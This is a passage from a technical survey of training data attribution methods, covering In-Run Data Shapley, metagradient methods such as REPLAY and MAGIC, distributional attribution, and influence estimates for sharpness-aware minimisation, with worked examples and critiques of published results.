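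$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives $6-2+6-2=8$. The shortcut gives $(2+2)\times(3-1)=8$. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut replaces one dot product over a million entries with two dot products over a thousand entries each.

A backward pass on the summed loss of the minibatch and the query already produces all these vectors, because each example's outputs affect only its own loss. Summing the products over all layers gives the full dot product. The training program can reuse the same vectors for the parameter update, leaving out the query's.

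Text is more complicated because each token contributes its own outer product. For two texts of $T$ tokens, the calculation compares every token of one with every token of the other, which fills two $T\times T$ tables. This saves memory only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. At 1,024 tokens the threshold is about 2.1 million weights, and forming the gradients is better for smaller layers. The second-order values need one more backward pass.

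Wang and colleagues measured the speed of training GPT-2 small on one A100 graphics processor:

| Training | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Without attribution | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing first-order Shapley values slows training by about 7%, and computing second-order values more than doubles the training time. The paper reports a speedup of more than 30 times over computing separate gradients, but these figures give speedups of 17 and 19 times.

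### Accuracy of the one-step values

To check the formulas, Wang and colleagues estimated the exact one-step values from 1,000 random orders of a minibatch, using a GPT-2 model at step 3,500 of its training on the Pile. The formulas' values had a rank correlation of 0.99 with these estimates at a learning rate of 0.0006, and still 0.79 at 0.005, which is far above the usual rates for pretraining. The second-order term did not noticeably improve predictions of the change in loss, so the first-order version is probably enough for most purposes.

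These correlations show that the approximation solves the one-step game well, but not that the values predict the effects of retraining. The paper reports no leave-one-out test or linear datamodeling score for the values.

Wang and colleagues compared In-Run Data Shapley with other methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image below a correctly labelled one, so guessing scores 0.5. In-Run Data Shapley scored 0.68, influence functions 0.65 and nearest-neighbour Shapley 0.76. Data Shapley estimated from 1,000 retrained models scored only 0.58, which they attribute to sampling error and randomness in training. The scores for In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions varied by about 0.05 between repetitions, so the 0.03 difference between them is too small to show that either is better.

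As in earlier work on data selection, the values were better for discarding bad examples than for picking a small set of good ones. Training on the 20% of images with the highest first-order values gave 34.4% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for a random 20%. Training on the top 80% gave 58.0%, compared with 55.9% for a random 80%.

### Cleaning pretraining data

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on a random sample of the Pile and valued each text by its effect on the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, even though the Pile's creators had already filtered the dataset. Some were plainly junk, such as long strings of digits, or blank pages in a collection of medical papers. Others looked normal and may have had negative values only because they differed from the validation texts.

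They then removed every text with a negative value and trained a new model for 10,000 steps. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Removing texts by their influence-function scores also helped, but slightly less. Results were similar with Pythia-410M.

The scale of this experiment is unclear. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes the sample as about 10 billion tokens, but its project page gives about 160 million. At 16 texts per step and at most 1,024 tokens per text, 20,000 steps use no more than 328 million tokens. The run that produced the values was twice as long as the run on the cleaned data, so the cleaning saves computation only if several models train on that data. A simple filter for blank pages and strings of digits might have achieved part of the gain, but the experiment compared the method only with influence functions.

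The values also show when during training a type of text is useful. For a mathematical query, scientific preprints had by far the largest share of the total value over the first 10,000 steps. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then became harmful, and finally had almost no effect. Average values in every domain shrank towards zero as training went on.

This need not contradict the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues, in which influence rises towards the end of pretraining, because the two methods measure different things. In-Run Data Shapley measures the immediate fall in loss, which gets smaller as the model improves. The embeddings estimate how much of an example's effect survives in the final model, and a late example has few later steps to erase it. The embeddings' pattern is also adjusted for the learning rate.

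### Paraphrased sources

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a training text gets credit for text that expresses the same content in different words. They chose three training texts and had GPT-4 write four new texts from each. One quoted the original, two paraphrased it to different degrees, and one covered a loosely related topic. For a passage about a Malaysian band, the loosely related text was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The table gives the original's average rank among about 320,000 training texts when each new text was the query.

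| Query | BM25 | Influence function | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| Loosely related topic | 20,917.3 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

The word-matching formula BM25 was better on the heavier paraphrases, which kept most of the names, but it ranked the original poorly when only the topic was similar. Wang and colleagues conclude that training data can contribute to an output without the model having memorised it, and that its owners should receive a share of royalties for such outputs. The ranks are weak support for a payment rule because they come from only three originals and don't show how much each text contributed. Most texts had values near zero, so even the 146th of 320,000 may have contributed very little.

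A broader test used queries from 16 parts of the Pile and measured how many of the 1,000 highest-valued training texts came from the same part as the query. The second-order values scored higher than influence functions on 15 of the 16 parts but lower than BM25 on 11.

### SGD values for models trained with AdamW

The formulas assume SGD, but the paper's appendix gives AdamW as the optimiser for the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. Under the heading "Difficulty in Extending to Adam", the paper acknowledges that Adam's normalisation prevents a direct extension, but defends SGD as a practical stand-in that worked in the experiments. In its conclusion, the paper says that the values can feasibly be defined for Adam but are hard to compute without forming each example's gradient.

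The values for these models therefore describe a series of hypothetical SGD steps, each starting from parameters AdamW had reached. Their sum need not match the fall in loss during the actual run. The accuracy tests cannot reveal this mismatch, because they also define the payoff by an SGD step. The cleaning experiment shows that the values can still be useful, but *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found them a poor guide to contributions under Adam.

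### Later steps and other runs

Even for a model trained with SGD, the values do not account for how later steps change an example's effect. TracIn has the same fault, and its score for the 10 in the four-number example keeps falling after the model has stopped changing. Each further step takes 0.30 from the value of the 10 and adds 0.15 to that of the 1, 0.10 to that of the 2 and 0.05 to that of the 3. These changes sum to zero, as they should for a step that leaves the model unchanged, but the individual values keep drifting apart. The second-order term does not correct this, because the four gradients sum to zero, which makes the term zero too.

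The cause is how the method combines the steps. Wang and colleagues describe the payoff for a subset of the training data as the total change in loss if only that subset were used. But each one-step game starts from the parameters that the full data set produced, and a model trained only on the subset would soon have different ones. The values can therefore show which training examples contributed to each improvement as it happened, but not what the model would have been like without a given example.

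The method also needs its validation examples before training starts. For later queries, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved checkpoints, as TracIn does, though they note that the choice of checkpoints can matter a great deal. Data value embeddings do not depend on the query, so they do not need validation examples in advance. Publishing the values also raises a privacy problem. According to *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026), sums that depend on the whole training path make it hard to limit how much one person's data could affect the published results.

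Finally, the values apply only to one training run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) contrasts them with averages over all the runs a learning algorithm might have produced. Recomputing the values for the same run gives the same numbers, but training again with the examples in a different order can change them. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend In-Run Data Shapley for explaining a particular model, and values based on retraining for judging how useful data are to a learning algorithm in general. Values based on retraining are ambiguous too, because a model trained on a tenth of the data could use the learning rate tuned for the full set or one tuned for the smaller set, and the choice can change the values considerably.

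## Exact derivatives of a training run, and variation between runs, 2025 to 2026

SOURCE and the data value embeddings approximate how an example's effect passes through the later steps of training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) showed how to differentiate a whole training run exactly, even for models with billions of parameters.

Give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss wherever training uses it, and let $f(w)$ be the query's loss after training with those weights. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1. Setting $w_i$ to 0 removes example $i$ and changes nothing else about the run. The metagradient is the vector of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights. An example that helps has a negative derivative, because extra weight on it lowers the query's loss, so the estimated leave-one-out effect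 is

$$\Delta_i(q)\approx-\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\Big|_{w=(1,\dots,1)}.$$

The derivative is exact, but the estimate is approximate because it assumes that $f$ changes linearly as the weight falls from 1 to 0. For plain SGD, this is the same calculation Hara and colleagues used, so in the ten-step run on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts that leaving out the 10 changes $\theta$ by $-1.36$, while the true change is $-1.52$.

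### REPLAY

The training state $s_t$ at step $t$ includes the parameters and anything the optimiser stores between steps. The update $h_t$ produces the next state, $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$. As in Hara and colleagues' method, a backward pass starts with the query's gradient, here $u_T$. At each earlier step, it differentiates the number $h_t(s_t,w)^\top u_{t+1}$ separately with respect to $w$ and $s_t$. The derivative with respect to $w$ is that step's contribution to the metagradient, and the derivative with respect to $s_t$ is $u_t$, which is used at step $t-1$.

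This pass needs the training states in reverse order. Running automatic differentiation on the whole program would store an intermediate result for every operation, which would take terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Storing only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much for large models. For GPT-2 small, 10,000 steps with Adam would fill about 15 terabytes, three times as much as the parameters alone, because Adam also keeps two moment estimates for each parameter.

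REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recomputes the others when the backward pass reaches them. For a run of 1,000 steps that it divides by ten at each level, it works as follows:

1. Rerun training and save the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Rerun from step 900 and save every tenth state, up to 990.
3. Rerun from step 990 and save every state.
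4. Differentiate backwards through these ten steps, delete their states, and do the same from step 980. When the block that starts at 900 is finished, go back to 800.

The computer holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000. It recomputes each step about once per level, so the total computation is about four training runs, including the original, plus the work of differentiation. With $T$ steps and $k$ branches at each level, REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and does the equivalent of about $1+\log_kT$ training runs. For 1,000 steps, two branches would require about 20 states and 11 runs, while 32 branches would require about 64 states and three runs.

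Recomputing a state works only if training is deterministic, so the data order, random changes to the images and every other random choice must be the same each time.

### When the derivative is useful

Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of ordinary training routines are often infinite, or finite but useless. The final model can depend so jaggedly on the example weights that the slope at one point barely predicts the effect of even a small change. The derivative is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the gradient $\nabla f$ only slightly. Doubling a small change in one example's weight should then roughly double the effect.

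Their test of smoothness takes three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second shifts the data slightly in a random direction, and the third shifts them twice as far in the same direction. The test checks whether each parameter moves the same way in both halves of the shift, and weights each parameter by the size of its net movement. Suppose one parameter moves by 0.2 and then 0.3, and another by 0.1 and then $-0.4$. The first keeps its direction and has a weight of 0.5, while the second reverses and has a weight of 0.3. The score is $(0.5-0.3)/0.8=0.25$, on a scale from $-1$ to 1.

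For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, widening the network, moving batch normalisation in front of the activation functions and scaling down the final output all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom found another workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The metagradient then excludes the influence that data had during those steps, although Wang and colleagues found that early examples can strongly influence the final model.

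When training is smooth, metagradients can directly guide changes to the data. Engstrom and colleagues used them to choose data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, by repeatedly adding copies of examples predicted to lower the loss on a target task and removing copies of others. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for data chosen by LESS and 41.2% for all the data. On a set of reasoning tasks it was 36.7%, compared with 35.2% for both alternatives. The gains are small, and the method showed signs of overfitting, since it adjusted about 270,000 counts to suit a handful of target examples. Metagradients had a larger effect in the team's attack on CIFAR-10, which altered a small fraction of the training images and cut a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

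### Predicting removals with MAGIC

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses REPLAY for attribution. To predict the query's loss after removing any group $G$, it adds the estimated effects of the members to the original loss:

$$f(\text{without }G)\approx f(1,\dots,1)-\sum_{i\in G}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

One metagradient therefore gives a prediction for every possible group. To test the predictions, they removed random subsets, retrained with all random choices fixed, and computed the linear datamodeling score. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later ran the same test of MAGIC on another ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

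| Task | Optimiser | MAGIC, 1% removed | MAGIC, 5% removed | TRAK and EK-FAC, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | SGD with momentum | 0.96 | – | at most 0.25 |
| Instruction data, Gemma-2B (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Adam | 0.97 | – | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 (Chen and colleagues) | SGD with momentum | 0.91 | 0.78 | – |
| TinyStories, 92M parameters (Chen and colleagues) | AdamW | 0.995 | 0.996 | – |

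Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, with similar results. MAGIC's predictions were close to the true losses in absolute terms, while TRAK's and EK-FAC's were of the wrong order of magnitude.

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because it tests predictions of one particular run, which is what MAGIC produces. TRAK averages over models, and even a perfect prediction of the average over random seeds would score below 1 on this test. The language-model tests also cover only fine-tuning. On TinyStories, fine-tuning lasted 256 steps, with a peak learning rate 120 times lower than in pretraining. Such a run changes the parameters little, which probably explains why a linear estimate was almost perfect.

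### Why Adam needs no new formula

Hara and colleagues' formula contains SGD's update rule, so it has to be changed for other optimisers. REPLAY differentiates whatever update the training program performs. For Adam, the state $s_t$ holds the parameters and both moment estimates, so the derivative includes an example's effect through all of them.

The first step of training shows the difference. With bias correction, Adam's first update divides the gradient by its own absolute value, so every parameter moves by the learning rate, however large its gradient is. A slight change in one example's weight changes the numerator and the denominator in the same proportion and leaves the step as it was. Automatic differentiation gives zero for this step, as it should. A formula that treats the second moment as a constant would report an effect. (The example can still affect later steps through the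 moments.)

Ilyas and Engstrom used Adam with decoupled weight decay in both of their language-model experiments, but they had to modify it. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is infinite at $v=0$, so a parameter with a tiny second moment can make the metagradient explode. They therefore added a constant inside the square root, $10^{-6}$ for Gemma-2B and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2. This also changes training. For example, a parameter with a typical gradient of 0.0001 has a second moment of about $10^{-8}$, so the GPT-2 constant shortens its steps by about 29%. They also set $\beta_2$ to 0.975 instead of the usual 0.999, which shortens the half-life of a gradient's weight in the second moment to about 27 steps. Chen and colleagues used 0.999 in the TinyStories run that scored 0.995.

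### The cost of many queries

For each query, MAGIC takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, so 500 queries would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. It was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC for a single CIFAR-10 query, but the computation those methods need hardly grows with the number of queries. MAGIC suits problems with one overall measure of performance. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot, by estimating how the weight of each existing demonstration affects performance on the target task.

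Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by differentiating combinations of queries. The metagradients of all the queries form a matrix with one row per query and one column per training example. Differentiation is linear, so a replay that starts from a weighted sum of the queries' losses returns the same weighted sum of their rows. If different queries depend on similar training data, a few such sums can reveal most of the matrix.

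Suppose the rows for two queries are $(1,2,0)$ and $(2,4,1)$. One replay for both queries together gives the sum of the rows, $(3,6,1)$. The method estimates each row as the closest multiple of this sum, which gives about $(0.98,1.96,0.33)$ and $(2.02,4.04,0.67)$. Finding the multiples requires the dot product of each unknown row with $(3,6,1)$. One extra pass, running forwards through training, provides these dot products for every query. It calculates how the final parameters would move if the example weights changed in the direction $(3,6,1)$. The dot product of that movement with a query's gradient equals the dot product of that query's row with $(3,6,1)$.

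The best combinations depend on the purpose. Of the two algorithms, MAGE picks combinations with large gradients, which minimises the total squared error in the matrix. SPELL estimates the length of each row as it goes and gives every query equal importance, which suits the linear datamodeling score. The table gives scores for 500 queries.

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
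|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Using a fifth of the replays loses about half of the score. SPELL is clearly better than random combinations, but it loses most of MAGIC's accuracy.

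A small total error can hide this. With 500 replays for 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, MAGE's overall error was less than 0.5%, but its average error per query was 45%. Row lengths differed by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the longest quarter of rows made up 99% of the matrix's squared size. On the quarter with the shortest rows, MAGE scored 0.35, SPELL 0.59 and MAGIC 0.88, so those queries can be predicted with the full calculation. The length of a query's gradient predicts the length of its row almost perfectly, so a user can check for this problem before running any replays.

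*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) removes the need to know the queries in advance. The method runs training forwards with the example weights shifted in random directions, and tracks higher derivatives as well as the first. This also addresses a fault in MAGIC and most other methods, which add up the effects of single examples. For the two documents that state the same fact, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be 1 if the corresponding document is removed and 0 if not. The query's loss is $1+2d_1d_2$. Both first derivatives are zero when nothing has been removed, so a first-order method predicts that removing both documents leaves the loss unchanged. The second-order term gives the correct rise of 2.

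Gunn proves that the prediction error can be made arbitrarily small with enough training time and storage. For an error of $\varepsilon$, training takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as long, and roughly that many models must be stored. An error of 0.1 therefore requires storing about 100 models, before logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, and so far the evidence for this comes from a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

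### Differences between runs

MAGIC's scores explain a single training run, and evidence from other methods suggests they may not hold for another run on the same data. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out effects between training runs that differed in their initial parameters, data order or batch size, and found average correlations of at most 0.15. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates attribution scores, and that different initial parameters caused more of it than different minibatches did.

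Even swapping the order of two training examples can change an example's score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the positions of two images of the same digit between runs. One image scored high when it came early and much lower when it came later.

Wang and colleagues relate the two questions by defining an expected leave-one-out effect, the average of the trajectory-specific effects over all possible initial parameters and minibatches. Running MAGIC on several seeds and averaging the results therefore estimates this expected effect, but the average cannot be used to explain one particular model.

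An average also discards information. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a training run as a random draw from a distribution of models, and ask how removing data would change that distribution. They estimate the change in three steps:

1. Train many models on the full data with different seeds.
2. For each model, estimate how its parameters would have differed without the example, by unrolling or with an influence function.
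3. Compare the query's outputs before and after this shift, across all the models.

The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a toy regression, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

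Ranking data by its effect on the mean across training runs gives a different order from ranking it by its effect on the variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained two small networks, one that predicts the strength of concrete and one that classifies digits, with random tenths of the data removed, using 50 seeds for each subset. The top tenth of subsets by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8% and 11% of their members in the two networks, about as many as two unrelated rankings would share. Influence functions found digit images whose removal made the outputs less variable, and retraining confirmed this. Across the wider tests, though, only exact unrolling predicted changes in variance well.

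Panda and colleagues measure an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish models trained with it from models trained without it. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average gains are equal, but someone who retrains once should remove the first, while someone who retrains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second. Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates its score from the steps of a single run, which saves computation, but the estimate reflects only one set of initial parameters.

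### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use the distributional view to explain why influence estimates for deep networks correlated poorly with leave-one-out retraining. They argue that the retraining was too noisy, whereas Basu and colleagues had taken the low correlations as a sign that the estimates were fragile. For the concrete network, the correlation between leave-one-out effects and predictions from unrolling was close to 0 when Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

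This shows that noise can hide a real effect, but the predictions came from unrolling and the network was small. Li and colleagues had already reduced the noise by training the models with and without an example from the same initial parameters and on the same minibatches, apart from the missing example. Their correlations on GPT-2 small were still no higher than 0.40.

The theoretical part of the argument concerns very long training runs. Let $r_t$ be the unrolled estimate of how removing example $z$ changes the parameters at step $t$. Each SGD step shrinks it by $\eta_tH_tr_t$, and each use of $z$ adds $\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$, which averages $\frac{\eta_t}{n}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$ per step. If the parameters settle at a local minimum, $r$ stops changing when the two balance:

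$$H\,r=\frac1n\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the influence function, as does the geometric series for repeated use of an example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove the result without assuming a constant learning rate, constant curvature or a convex loss. In directions where the loss is completely flat, $r$ can also contain a part that depends on the run's history and that the influence function does not capture.

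The theorem requires the learning rate to fall towards zero, but slowly enough that the rates add up to infinity. The parameters must converge quickly enough to a local minimum, because the estimate diverges at a saddle point. The example's gradient must also have no component along the flat directions.

In a test on the concrete data, the correlation between predictions from unrolling and from influence functions rose to about 0.9 during training, and was higher at lower learning rates. The query's gradient had almost no component in the flat directions, so the missing part had little effect on this test. A large language model whose training stops well before a minimum is much further from these conditions. The proof also covers only SGD, not Adam.

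## Attribution for sharpness-aware minimisation, 2025

The estimates so far assume that each training step uses gradients computed at the model's current parameters. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes them at slightly different parameters, and the training data determine how they differ. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make models more accurate on new data. It looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. If $L$ is the average training loss, SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the parameters, plus a weight-decay term:

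$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert e\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+e)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM treats the loss as a straight line over that distance. The worst point then lies directly uphill, at

$$\theta^+=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}.$$

At each step, SAM computes the minibatch gradient at $\theta_t$, uses it to find $\theta_t^+$, computes the gradient again there, and applies this second gradient to the original parameters:

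$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,\nabla L_{B_t}(\theta_t^+).$$

A SAM step takes about twice as much computation as an SGD step. On CIFAR-100, SAM lowered the error of a wide ResNet from 18.8% to 16.5%, although Foret and colleagues let SGD train for up to twice as many epochs.

### Two ways an example affects a step

As in SGD, a training example contributes its own gradient, here evaluated at $\theta_t^+$. It also helps determine $\theta_t^+$, and so changes the gradients of the other examples in the minibatch.

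Suppose a minibatch contains examples A and B with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A's loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction, B's loss is linear, and $\rho=0.1$. SAM moves the weights diagonally, which changes A's gradient to $(1.71,0.71)$ and leaves B's at $(0,1)$, for a total of $(1.71,1.71)$. Without B, SAM moves the weights along the first axis, and A's gradient becomes $(2,0)$. Including B therefore changes the total by $(-0.29,1.71)$, of which $(0,1)$ is B's own gradient and $(-0.29,0.71)$ is B's effect on A's gradient.

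The size of the second effect depends on the version of SAM. Foret and colleagues divide each minibatch among several processors, and each processor computes its own perturbation, so only examples on the same processor interact in this way. *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) studies 1-SAM, which computes a separate perturbation for each example, so removing B would leave A's gradient in that step unchanged.

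Even then, an example's contribution differs from its ordinary gradient. Baek and colleagues show that in logistic regression, 1-SAM multiplies the gradient of an example with inputs $x$ by

$$\frac{\sigma(-m+\rho\lVert x\rVert)}{\sigma(-m)},$$

where $m$ is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and grows with its confidence. If $\rho\lVert x\rVert=1$, this factor is 2.6 for a well-fitted example with $m=4$, but only 1.08 for a misclassified one with $m=-2$. Ordinary gradients would therefore understate the relative contribution of well-fitted examples.

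### SAM-IF and SAM-HIF

Ren, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adapted influence functions to SAM. To see what their formulas include, start from a point where SAM on the full data set, with weight decay, has stopped moving:

$$\nabla L(\theta^+)+\lambda\theta=0 .$$

Give example $z$ a little extra weight and differentiate, as in the original derivation. The extra weight changes the parameters and the perturbation as well as the loss. For the removal of $z$ from $n$ examples, the result is

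$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n\big[H^+(I+D)+\lambda I\big]^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta^+)+H^+b_z\big].$$

Here $H^+$ is the Hessian of $L$ at $\theta^+$, and $D$ is the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the parameters. The vector $b_z$ is the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weight on $z$ when the parameters stay fixed. With $g=\nabla L(\theta)$, it is

$$b_z=\frac{\rho}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big(I-\frac{gg^\top}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\Big)\nabla\ell(z;\theta).$$

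The bracket removes the part of the example's gradient parallel to $g$, because that part can change only the total gradient's length, not its direction.

The simplest estimate of Ren and colleagues, SAM-IF, treats the perturbation as fixed, which sets both $D$ and $b_z$ to zero:

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n\,(H^++\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^+).$$

This is an ordinary influence function with the training gradient and the Hessian computed at the perturbed parameters. Their fuller estimate, SAM-HIF, includes $D$:

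$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac1n\big[(H^++\lambda I)(I+D)\big]^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^+).$$

Ren and colleagues present SAM-HIF as a full account of an example's effect on sharpness, but it leaves out $b_z$. They justify the omission by arguing that the example's direct effect on the perturbation vanishes as its extra weight goes to zero. It does, but the parameter change they want to estimate vanishes at the same rate, so this is not a reason to drop the term. In their appendix, they instead say that dropping it saves computation.

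The missing term need not be small. Foret and colleagues recommend $\rho=0.05$ as a default. If the total gradient has length 0.001, as it might late in training, $\rho/\lVert g\rVert$ is 50.

### The missing weight-decay term

Ren and colleagues start from a different condition for the optimum, $\nabla L(\theta^+)=0$. They first write the derivative of the SAM objective correctly, including $\lambda\theta$, and then simplify it with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum. The theorem justifies dropping the term for changes in the perturbation, because small changes around a maximum have no first-order effect, but not $\lambda\theta$, which does not depend on the perturbation.

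The error appears with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. With $\rho=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the SAM objective has its minimum at $\theta=3.73$, and the worst nearby point is 3.63. The gradient of the training loss at that nearby point is $-0.37$, not zero, and it cancels the regularisation term $\lambda\theta=0.37$.

The printed condition can fail even without weight decay. The minimum is then at 4, and the points 3.9 and 4.1 are equally bad, with gradients of $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The theorem gives a single derivative only if there is a single worst point.

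The mistake is harmless in SAM-IF because Ren and colleagues add $\lambda$ to the Hessian anyway. In SAM-HIF, however, $\lambda$ is multiplied by $I+D$ when it should stand alone. The extra term, $\lambda D$, can be large when the total gradient is small.

### SAM-GIF

The third estimate, SAM-GIF, follows the training run. It adds up the example's perturbed gradients over the steps that used it:

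$$\Delta\theta\approx\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t^+).$$

Ren and colleagues derive this formula by differentiating the SAM updates and dropping every term that contains a Hessian. The dropped terms describe how later steps shrink or amplify a change. The formula also omits the example's effect on the perturbation. In the case of example B above, it includes only $(0,1)$ of the full $(-0.29,1.71)$.

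SAM-GIF resembles TracIn with perturbed gradients, but it multiplies the sum by the query's gradient at the final model, not at each checkpoint. This makes it even closer to Hydra, which also ignores all later curvature. As with TracIn, the estimated effect can keep growing after the model has stopped changing.

The published formula also has the wrong sign for editing a model. Removing an example should undo its training steps, but the final theorem subtracts the sum above from the trained parameters, which amounts to training on the example again. The equation just before the theorem has the correct sign, but the algorithm in the appendix has the same error as the theorem. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

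Differentiating the whole run with REPLAY would in principle include every omitted term. But SAM divides by the length of the gradient, so its perturbation can change direction sharply when that length is close to zero. This could make the metagradient as unhelpful as tiny second moments can make it under Adam.

### Accuracy after random removals

Ren and colleagues first tested whether their formulas could replace retraining. They removed random images from a wide ResNet's training data, then either retrained the network with SAM or used one of the formulas to edit its parameters. They label SAM-IF "SAM-HIF (fast)" in their tables.

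| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Seconds | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Seconds | Mini-ImageNet accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.9500 | 3,517 | 0.7890 | 3,244 | 0.6835 | 683 |
| SAM-IF | 0.9323 | 11.1 | 0.7208 | 13.1 | 0.6478 | 11.3 |
| SAM-HIF | 0.9443 | 41.5 | 0.7213 | 42.4 | 0.6516 | 39.2 |
| SAM-GIF | 0.9497 | 4.9 | 0.7227 | 6.9 | 0.6446 | 5.9 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM-GIF came within 0.0003 of retraining and was about 700 times as fast. Its reported spread between repetitions was 0.014, so such a close match is partly luck. On CIFAR-100, all three estimates fell almost seven percentage points short of retraining.

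Matching the accuracy of a retrained model is weak evidence that the scores of individual examples are right. Removing a few per cent of a large data set at random hardly changes a network's accuracy, so a method that returned the original network unchanged might match retraining just as well. Ren and colleagues do not report the unedited network's accuracy, so readers cannot tell whether the edits brought it closer to that of the retrained network. Two networks with the same accuracy can also make different mistakes. An edit for a random group depends only on the sum of its members' estimated effects, so errors in the individual estimates can cancel. Ren and colleagues report neither leave-one-out correlations nor linear datamodeling scores.

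Removing the images with the highest scores is a harder test, because accuracy should then fall. Removing the top 10% on CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 0.843 with retraining, 0.821 with SAM-IF, 0.841 with SAM-HIF and 0.831 with SAM-GIF. An unchanged network would presumably have done better, so the edits had a similar overall effect to retraining. The fall also suggests that the SAM-GIF code used the correct sign, although a large enough edit in almost any direction would lower accuracy.

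### Wrong labels, TRAK and EK-FAC

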